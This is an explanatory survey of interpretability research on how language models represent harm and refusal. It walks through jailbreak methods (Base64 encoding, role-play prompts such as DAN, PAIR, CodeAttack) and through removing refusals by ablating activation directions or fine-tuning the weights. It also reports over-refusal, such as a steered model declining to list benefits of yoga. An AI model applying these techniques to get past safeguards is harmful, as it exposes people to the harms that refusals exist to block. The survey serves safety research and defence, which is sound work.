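# Whether a model's harmlessness is one concept or many context-bound pieces

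## What the question means and how it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, and in doing so picks up languages, codes, facts and skills. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, through safety training, to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. They hope to instil harmlessness, the tendency to decline harmful requests and avoid causing harm.

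Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the form the request takes. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked Claude v1.3, then a leading model from Anthropic, what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign. It refused. When they sent the same question in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, it answered. The meaning had not changed, and the model could evidently read the encoded version. Safety training may have taught the model not to help with vandalism, or it may have taught it only to apologize in response to certain kinds of English sentences.

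That model is long obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that when a harmful request appeared word for word in the input, models behaved safely 100% of the time on average with no surrounding material and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of it. When the researchers split the same request into scattered pieces that the model had to find and combine, models behaved safely far less often, though some held up fairly well.

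### Two pictures of what a model learns

On one view, a model has a single general concept of harm. Whatever the context of a request (its language, encoding, medium or framing, or whether it calls for words or actions), the model interprets the request, compares its meaning with the concept, and refuses if the two match. On this view, the stop-sign case is a fault in the processing around the concept, and fixing it should lead the model to refuse without being taught again that vandalism is bad.

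On the rival view, safety training produces many narrow responses with no single concept behind them, each triggered by situations similar to those where training rewarded it. A model might have one habit for harmful questions asked bluntly in English, another for requests to write malware, and none for requests encoded in Base64. If so, we should expect it to fail in unfamiliar contexts, and fixing a failure in one context may not help in others.

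In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether certain parameters encode "a unified concept of harmfulness" or a set of separate capabilities. When they deleted parameters that supported one type of harmful answer, such as malware, the model also produced less harmful material of other types. This favours a unified concept, as does their finding of shared parameters behind emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. But their main result concerns the *production* of harmful text, which they found to be separable from the ability to recognize it. For languages, the title of *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) states the one-concept position, while *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes internal safety signals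 that are entangled with the identity of the language.

The most general statement of the context-bound view comes from shard theory, which began as an account of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, 2022) proposes that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form when something rewarding happens. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain registers a reward, and the thoughts that led to the smile become more likely to recur in similar company. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) extends the idea to artificial networks, where reward strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before it, and these run again when similar inputs appear. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes shards as loosely coupled subnetworks that compete to steer behaviour and that each activate when the present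 situation resembles past rewarded ones.

None of these writers was trying to explain jailbreaks (ways of presenting a request that get an answer the model would normally refuse), and Udell thought the programme was unlikely to succeed. But their reasoning also applies to refusal. If training rewards a model for declining harmful requests in plain English, it strengthens a computation that responds to harmful requests in plain English. How far that computation also responds to other requests is an open question.

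Shard theory does not, however, rule out a shared concept. Udell notes that shards may share their feature detectors (the parts of a network that register what is in the input) or keep private ones. If they share them, a single model of the world feeds every shard. A language model could therefore have one representation of harm and many context-bound responses that draw on it, with a strong link to refusal in some contexts and none in others. Whether recognition of harm is shared between contexts and whether the response to it is shared are thus separate questions.

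Wei and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on the training data. Pretraining covers a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training does, so a model gains capabilities that its safety training doesn't cover. They called this mismatched generalization. In their clearest example, a large model learns the Base64 encoding during pretraining, but safety training probably includes nothing so unnatural. They also identified a second cause, competing objectives, in which a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to refuse and its training to follow instructions or continue text naturally. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, because safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated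 as the model's capabilities.

Their account has shaped most later work, but it does not establish which of the two pictures is right. It describes where refusal fails and why the training data would lead one to expect those failures. An encoded request might get past refusal because no habit covers it, or just as easily because the decoded meaning never reaches a fully general concept of harm in a usable form.

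### The same meaning, the same safety

Testing either picture requires requests that differ only in form. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition on such requests. It pairs inputs from two sets so that the members of each pair have the same meaning and are equally harmful, such as an instruction in English and the same instruction in Welsh, or a request made in one message and the same request spread over several. A system is safe with respect to that pairing if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. Strong structural safety generalization requires this to hold for all versions of a request with the same meaning. The weak version narrows the research problem to attacks that also have a simple explanation and work on several models and for many harmful goals.

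The pairing reveals differences that are lost in the averages. Across all the models tested, single-message text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-message ones 24.1%. But of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and another 8.3% worked only as a single message, so the two forms often succeeded on different requests.

Such inconsistency counts less against a single concept than it might seem. Broomfield and colleagues point out that people show framing effects too, judging the same outcome differently when someone describes it as a gain or as a loss, and few would infer that people have no concept of gain. They add, however, that a person would be unlikely to react very differently to one message and to several. Consistency doesn't prove that a model has a single concept either. A model that refused everything would satisfy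 the definition perfectly, and a system with a filter in front of it might also satisfy it. When the researchers had GPT-4o first rewrite each input as plain English and then checked whether it refused the rewritten version, the success rate of two strong image-based attacks fell from 44% to 6%. This made the system more consistent without changing the model's idea of harm.

### Three ways to fail

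To refuse a harmful request, a model must work out what the request says, represent it as harmful, and decline. Each step can fail. In a comprehension failure, the model doesn't work out what the request says. In a recognition failure, it understands the request but doesn't represent it as harmful. In an enforcement failure, it represents the request as harmful but answers anyway. The distinction between recognition and enforcement failures rests on evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) that a model's internal judgement of harm is separate from its decision to refuse, and that the two can disagree.

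Most experiments report only an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Simple arithmetic shows how much this leaves out. Let *c* be the share of requests that the model understands, *r* the share of those that it represents as harmful, and *e* the share of recognized requests that it refuses. If the model answers everything else that it understands, then

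ASR = c(1 − re)

A success rate of 20% can come from a model that understands every request and refuses 80% of them, or from one that understands only a quarter of requests and refuses a fifth of those. The two look equally safe, but if the second model came to understand every request (*c* = 1) and nothing else changed, its success rate would rise to 80%. Even a precise success rate can't separate a failure of recognition (*r*) from a failure of enforcement (*e*), because it depends only on the product of the two.

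This is a practical problem. Under the scoring that Broomfield and colleagues used, a zero means that the model either refused or failed to decode the request. Their image attacks in Welsh and Tamil succeeded 8.58% of the time, against 22.35% for the English equivalents, which might suggest that models are more careful in those languages. In fact the models properly understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions that came as images, compared with 44.82% of those that came as text. (The success rate can exceed the comprehension rate presumably because any sign of engagement, in any of several runs, counted as a success.)

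Studies also disagree on what counts as a success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, whatever its quality, and kept an "unclear" category for cases such as a model that had not understood the request. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions, from any non-refusal to an answer that is correct, complete and usable, and adopts the strict end. A garbled answer to a half-understood request would succeed by Wei and colleagues' standard but not by the stricter one, so success rates from different studies are often not comparable.

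A model's internal signals help distinguish failures that look the same in a table of success rates. *HARC* (2026) compares how three jailbreaks affect internal signals of harmfulness and refusal while the model reads the prompt. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which is an enforcement failure. PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewording a request, lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal rose. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. The harmfulness signal partly returned once the model began to write its answer, so a finding that the model did not recognize the harm depends on when the signal is measured.

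### Reading a model's activations, and changing them

As a model processes text, it keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. The vector's values at a given layer, written *h*, are the model's activations there. Much research on refusal assumes that a property such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction, a line in the space of these vectors along which the property varies.

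The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that introduced the refusal direction, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations in each group. Subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length 1 gives

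v = (mean harmful − mean harmless) / ‖mean harmful − mean harmless‖

Three operations use this vector:

- Scoring: s = h·v measures how far an activation lies along the direction.
- Ablation: h′ = h − v(v·h) removes that component and leaves the rest of the activation alone.
- Steering: h′ = h + λv pushes the activation along the direction, with λ setting the strength.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean scores 1.4. A new request with h = (2, 1) scores 2.0, so it looks harmless. Ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Steering the original h with λ = 5 changes it to (5, 5), which scores 7.0, higher than the harmful mean.

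What a direction represents depends on how researchers obtained it and what it does. A harmfulness direction separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. A refusal direction has to pass a causal test in which ablating it stops refusals and steering along it causes them.

A probe, a more flexible way of reading activations, is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, training sets the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A third tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits an activation into a sum h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and only a few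 of the strengths fᵢ are nonzero at a time. Each term is a feature, ideally one that a person can interpret, and researchers can ablate it by subtracting it from the activation.

### Why reading a property is not enough

A probe that picked out harmful requests in Base64 with an AUC of 0.95 would not show that the model recognizes the harm, because the model may not use the information that the probe finds. Belinkov (2021) raised this problem in *Probing Classifiers*, after early work had largely overlooked it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

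Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that align with a probe are also the ones that affect a model's answer. They studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it answered true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. They ranked the model's features once by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth and once by how sensitive the answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top features were shared between the two lists. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The study covers one model and a task about truth, not harm, but a probe for harm could mislead in the same way. Probes can also miss activations that do affect the answer. In image models that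 count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that changed the model's count when researchers replaced them, even though probes could read little about the count from them.

Interventions are therefore needed, but they have their own problems. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation may move an activation to a region that is meaningless to the model, and describes one model that produced nonsense as a result. A model that produces nonsense has stopped refusing, but this reveals little about how it represents refusal, so a good experiment checks that the output still makes sense and compares the effect with that of a random direction. The best direction for reading a concept is also not always the best for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the two differed in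 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and that the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. If a probe direction fails to steer a model, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### What each picture predicts

The two pictures predict different results when something learned or measured in one context is applied in another. One can test whether a probe, an intervention, the model's refusals, or the effect of new training transfers. All four tests need a check that the model understands the requests in the second context, since otherwise a failure to understand them will look like a missing concept. The probe test also needs harmful and harmless examples that match in topic and format, or the probe may transfer by detecting topic or format instead of harmfulness.

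Most real results will fall between the extremes, and the pattern across tests is more informative than any single test. For example, if a model has a shared concept of harm but links it to refusal only in certain contexts, probes for harm should transfer well to new contexts, but refusal behaviour should not.

| Test | One general concept | Many context-bound responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe for harm in one context and apply it in another | AUC stays high | AUC falls towards 0.5 |
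| Find a direction in one context, then ablate it or steer with it in another | Refusal changes about as much in both | Refusal changes mainly in the original context |
| Make the same request in both contexts | Refusal rates match wherever the model understands the request | Refusal rates differ even where it understands equally well |
| Train the model to refuse in one context and test it in another | Refusals of harmful requests rise in both | Refusals rise in the trained context and close relatives of it |

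## How a model gets from harmful content to a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of an ordinary refusal. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features in place of the neurons that process information at each token. For a given prompt, they worked backwards from the first word of the response to find the features that contributed to it, the features that contributed to those, and so on. The stand-in is an imperfect copy, so the resulting map is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppressed groups of features in the real model and observed the effects.

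### Bleach and ammonia

One of their prompts was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. No word in the request is alarming, and Claude will write an advertisement for either product alone. But mixed together they give off chloramine, a toxic gas, so the model has to infer the danger before it has a reason to refuse. It does refuse, starting with its usual "I apologize".

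The path to that "I" starts with features for the words "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia". These activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. Other features represent that a human has made a request and that an assistant should respond. Together they activate a cluster of general "harmful request" features, then features for the idea that the assistant should refuse, and finally features that make the model likely to start its refusal with "I". A side branch leads to features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features normally suppress. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model learned to suppress them through heavy training towards a stock apology.

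They then suppressed three of these groups in turn. Without the features for the danger of mixing the products, the rest of the refusal chain stopped activating and Claude wrote the advertisement. It did eventually add a warning, because the suppression did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own answer. Without the "harmful request" features, Claude also did not refuse, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. Without the features for the human and the assistant, it skipped the apology and immediately warned the user not to mix the two chemicals.

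The second result separates recognizing a danger from recognizing a harmful request. Claude's knowledge that the mixture is dangerous still shaped its answer, but Claude no longer treated the request as harmful. A recognition failure can therefore occur even when a model has knowledge of the danger.

The "harmful request" features cover more than household chemicals. Lindsey and colleagues estimated the connections between features across prompts, and found that features for assassination, criminals and blackmail feed into a general harmful-request feature. The specific features mostly activate on the kind of text found in pretraining, while the general ones activate on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a human and an assistant. When the researchers trained their feature-finding tool on pretraining text alone, it found very few refusal features. They suggest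 that a model learns many categories of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning (the later training that includes safety training) then connects these categories to general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusal.

If this is right, Claude's harmlessness is partly one concept and partly many context-bound pieces. Many kinds of harm activate something general in Claude that causes refusals. But fine-tuning has assembled it from specific parts, and it would not respond to a danger that isn't connected to it. It also typically responds to harm in an assistant's conversation, and much less to harm in general text. Refusal could therefore fail in a new context because the specific danger features do not activate, or because the input does not look like a user's request.

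The evidence is limited because the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, the examples they published were successes, and they grouped features by hand. Even the general part may not be a single unit, because across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, and these fell loosely into several groups by meaning.

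### Traces of pretraining in the failures

If fine-tuning connects concepts the model already has, accidents of pretraining should affect where refusals later fail. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide behavioral evidence of this. They took small models with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of text, with three runs per collection that differed only in their random seed. They then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

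For each pair of models, the researchers measured the correlation between their non-refusal rates across prompts. It was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, and 0.779 for models from runs on different text. Rerunning pretraining changed which jailbreaks worked far more than reordering the safety training did, and most of that change occurred even when the text stayed the same. The result held when the researchers replaced the safety examples in the first stage of fine-tuning with other public ones.

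This fits the wiring account but does not confirm it, because Chang and colleagues compared the models' refusals, not their circuits. It also does not show that safety training is unimportant, since all the models compared had received the same safety training. It is a reason to be cautious about studies of a single model, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. When pretraining was rerun, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in only 27% of model pairs, so some details of a refusal mechanism may be specific to one run.

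### A single direction for refusal

An earlier study, by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, started from the other end of the path, the decision to refuse. They tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means vector for every layer and every token position after the user's instruction, then kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and best induced them when added, with the least effect on other behaviour.

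Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance.

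The ablation was less effective in some settings. The researchers also made it permanent by editing the models' weights, then tested the edited models on a separate set of harmful requests. Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 84% of them. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 23% with its default system prompt. Further tests suggested that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference.

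A shared refusal direction is weaker evidence for a shared concept of harm than it may appear. A model could recognize each kind of harm separately and still trigger every refusal through one common direction near the output. Ablating that direction could then stop refusals of every kind, even though the model had no single concept of harm.

The result also comes from models that answered immediately, but many current models write out a chain of thought first. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The experiments varied whether the steering direction came from the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning, and whether the model kept its original reasoning, wrote it again under steering, or answered without it. In models that reason first, a judgement of harm can also reach the answer through the written reasoning.

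### Refusal cones

Even in models that answer immediately, other directions besides the 2024 one can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimization. They adjusted a random vector until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

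They then searched for whole regions of such directions, in the shape of a cone. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another. The cone they span is every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_Nb_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

apart from zero itself. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, in which the two parts would pull against each other. For the region to count as a refusal cone, every direction inside it has to control refusal, including all the mixtures. This is a stronger requirement than having N directions that each work alone.

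The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They judged each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest samples became less effective, especially in smaller models, so five is not a sharp limit.

Perpendicular directions can interact, so they are not necessarily separate mechanisms. If r and v are at right angles, ablating v from an activation leaves the component along r unchanged at that point, but later layers can mix the two. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along r and 3 along v, and a later layer adds the v component, whenever it is positive, to the r component. The r component then ends up at 5. If we ablate v first, the later layer has nothing to add, and the r component stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference in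 practice when they ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions and the other became weaker in later layers.

They therefore defined a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions have it if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that met this definition, though each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more produced more than ablating the original difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

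Refusal therefore seems to have several partly separate controls, but the researchers did not show that these belong to separate contexts, with one handling requests in code, for example, and another handling blunt questions. They optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which they say may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 types of refusal, although steering with them has much the same effect.

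### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Models refused the harmful requests that Arditi and colleagues used and answered the harmless ones, so the direction between the two groups could reflect the harmfulness of the requests, the models' refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tries to distinguish the two.

Chat models receive each instruction inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to end the turn. When the researchers removed these tokens but left the instructions intact, models refused far fewer harmful instructions. This suggested that the decision to refuse sometimes forms during the closing tokens, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

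To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers studied harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was only about 0.1.

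The steering results matter more than the near-right angle, which, as the cones show, does not prove independence. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers therefore asked models whether an instruction, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm. The models were to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so recognizing harm called for an agreeable word. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the instruction were harmful, while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

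The cake example alone is ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word used to refuse. In the reverse case, from the researchers' conference slides, the model correctly answered "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Refusal steering pushed the model towards "No" even when that meant calling a bomb harmless. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, the researchers accepted that their refusal direction may be shallow and may produce words of refusal without any higher-level decision to decline.

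The harmfulness direction may have its own weakness, because it is measured at the last token of the instruction. That token may be a noun, a question mark or a full stop, whereas the closing tokens are the same for every prompt. If harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, the direction will partly reflect the ending. The steering results suggest that it probably captures more than that, since a direction for punctuation should not make the model treat a cake as hazardous.

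### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measures the harmfulness and refusal signals on three families of jailbreak: apparent nonsense added to a request, persuasive rewording, and ready-made prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some prompts, most clearly the persuasive ones. A detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal flagged 75% of the persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. Qwen2 evidently encoded most of these prompts as harmful but still answered them.

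An earlier study points more towards failures of recognition. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four models. In most models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. The size of the drop varied by type but was not clearly related to how often that type worked. The largest drops came from prompts that buried the harmful question among innocent writing tasks. One of these, which mixed the question with requests for poems, succeeded only about 30% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B, while a role-play prompt that cast the same model as an amoral confidant lowered the signal much less and succeeded 97% of the time.

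The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because they measured at different places. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vector from the tag that closes the instruction, and they noted that Arditi and colleagues had linked activations there to the decision to refuse. Some of the drops that Ball and colleagues recorded in the model's recognition of harm may therefore have been drops in its tendency to refuse. When they averaged over all the tokens, they reached similar conclusions, but the drops were smaller in three of the four models. They describe their results as correlational.

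Another experiment by Ball and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks that look very different to a reader have a shared effect on the model's activations. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted this vector while the model processed other types that had previously worked. In most cases, fewer than 5% still succeeded. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size instead, between 57% and 71% did. Adding the jailbreak vectors while the model processed plain harmful requests also produced harmful answers, so the shared effect appears to help cause the failure to refuse.

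### Tying recognition to refusal

If a model often recognizes harm without refusing, an obvious remedy is to strengthen the link between the two. *HARC*, named after its training method, Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, aims to do this. It first compares the harmfulness and refusal directions at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions are most similar around layer 12 and then diverge, most strongly between layers 20 and 28. In those late layers, a prompt can activate one without the other.

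The researchers also derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the answer were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. At layer 12, all four were entangled. During harmful answers, both signals rose strongly under the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, but too late to stop the answer. Under CodeAttack, they rose only moderately.

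The refusal signal is raised on PAIR prompts, so the attack should have failed if that signal alone decided refusal. Either other controls matter, as the cone results suggest, or a strong signal at layer 27 does not guarantee that the rest of the model will use it.

HARC trains small additional weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the equivalent for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the loss that training tries to reduce is

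L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.7 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is the sum of whatever positive similarities remain, so training pushes both towards zero or below. The same terms apply to the activations during the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its output on harmless prompts close to the original.

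This formula rewards the model for having both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, but it doesn't make one signal depend on the other. After training, though, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama) and in the layers after them, so the two signals did become somewhat coupled.

The researchers tested the method with four jailbreaks and with harmless requests from XSTest, a test set designed to detect when models refuse too much. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data simply to write refusals and helpful answers.

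| Model and training | Average jailbreak success | CodeAttack success | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

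HARC cut jailbreak success by more than a factor of four in both models and reduced needless refusals on XSTest. On a second test of needless refusals, Llama's rate rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%, while Qwen's fell. Average scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions barely changed. Some of HARC's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from the term that protects its behaviour on harmless prompts rather than from the coupling.

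CodeAttack was the exception. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models more vulnerable to it, so training them to refuse harmful requests in one form weakened their refusal of harmful requests in another. HARC helped only a little, and the activations for CodeAttack prompts stayed close to those for harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the success rates of the other three attacks to below 1%, while CodeAttack's fell from 68.8% to 24.2%.

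*HARC* attributes this resistance to a weak training signal where activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions, but the loss as written pulls on an activation most strongly at a right angle. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the attack prompts used in testing, so training could affect them only to the extent that the model already processed them like the harmful requests it had seen. DAN and PAIR leave one of the two signals in place, while CodeAttack leaves almost nothing of either for training to strengthen. *HARC* likewise describes its method as amplifying existing recognition, and suggests including disguised requests among the examples that define the directions.

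Someone with access to the weights could also easily undo the repair by fine-tuning the model on roughly 160 harmful examples, and the researchers did not test attacks designed specifically against HARC. Recognition of harm seems sturdier. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal judgement that those instructions were harmful.

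## Whether different kinds of harm share one representation

If a model has a single concept of harm, it has to cover things as different as malware, racial abuse, poisoning and the exposure of a stranger's address, which share little vocabulary. The most direct test varies the kind of harm and keeps the context fixed, usually as plain typed requests in English. Researchers have run this test by reading models' activations and by intervening in the models, and the results only partly agree.

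### Fifty-five probes, nearly one direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied the probes to the output of its attention layers, which move information between tokens. They used ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm, and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, as harmless examples. Each probe's weights give the direction it uses to detect its kind of harm. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data.

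The 55 directions could have been unrelated. To see how many dimensions they really occupy, the researchers stacked them in a matrix and split it into perpendicular components with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The effective rank is the smallest number of components m for which

(s₁² + … + s_m²) / (s₁² + … + s₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

If the only nonzero strengths were 10, 2 and 1, the first component would account for 100/105 of the total squared strength, or just over 95%, and the effective rank would be 1. The actual effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last.

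Related concepts do not always collapse into so few dimensions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) probed a small model, OLMo-2 1B, for six moral foundations, the basic moral concerns that one psychological theory proposes. The six directions it found occupied about five dimensions throughout the early training it covered. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough.

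The small remaining differences between the 55 directions did not track the type of harm. When Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader harm categories no better than chance. With ten prompts per kind of harm, much of the difference may be noise.

Without intervention, Llama responded safely to 89% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating either the main direction or all 55 directions raised this to 91%. With steering along the main direction at the best setting, every response was safe, and the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, fell from 94% to 50%. In a second model, Qwen2-7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering.

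Pushing a model hard along a direction can change its behaviour even if the model barely uses that direction. Ablation is a better test of use, and here it had almost no effect. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model holds further information about harm outside the directions they removed. When they ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes still averaged 87% accuracy. That figure is a weak measurement, because each probe was tested on a held-out tenth of the text from ten harmful prompts, or about one prompt's worth. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar test but concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along the recovered direction.

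### The same directions during training

Maruyama and Pace used far more data and followed the directions through training. They studied 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 3 7B, from random initialization to the finished assistant. For each of seven kinds of harm, they took up to 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and computed a difference-of-means direction against Alpaca prompts. Their exploratory report is on LessWrong, where an automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with AI help. The rejection was not based on the experiments, and they released the code and data, but the work has probably had little outside scrutiny.

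The seven directions stayed related but never merged. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster. Discrimination and hate speech were further from it, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Most of this arrangement was in place by the middle of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, then moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction.

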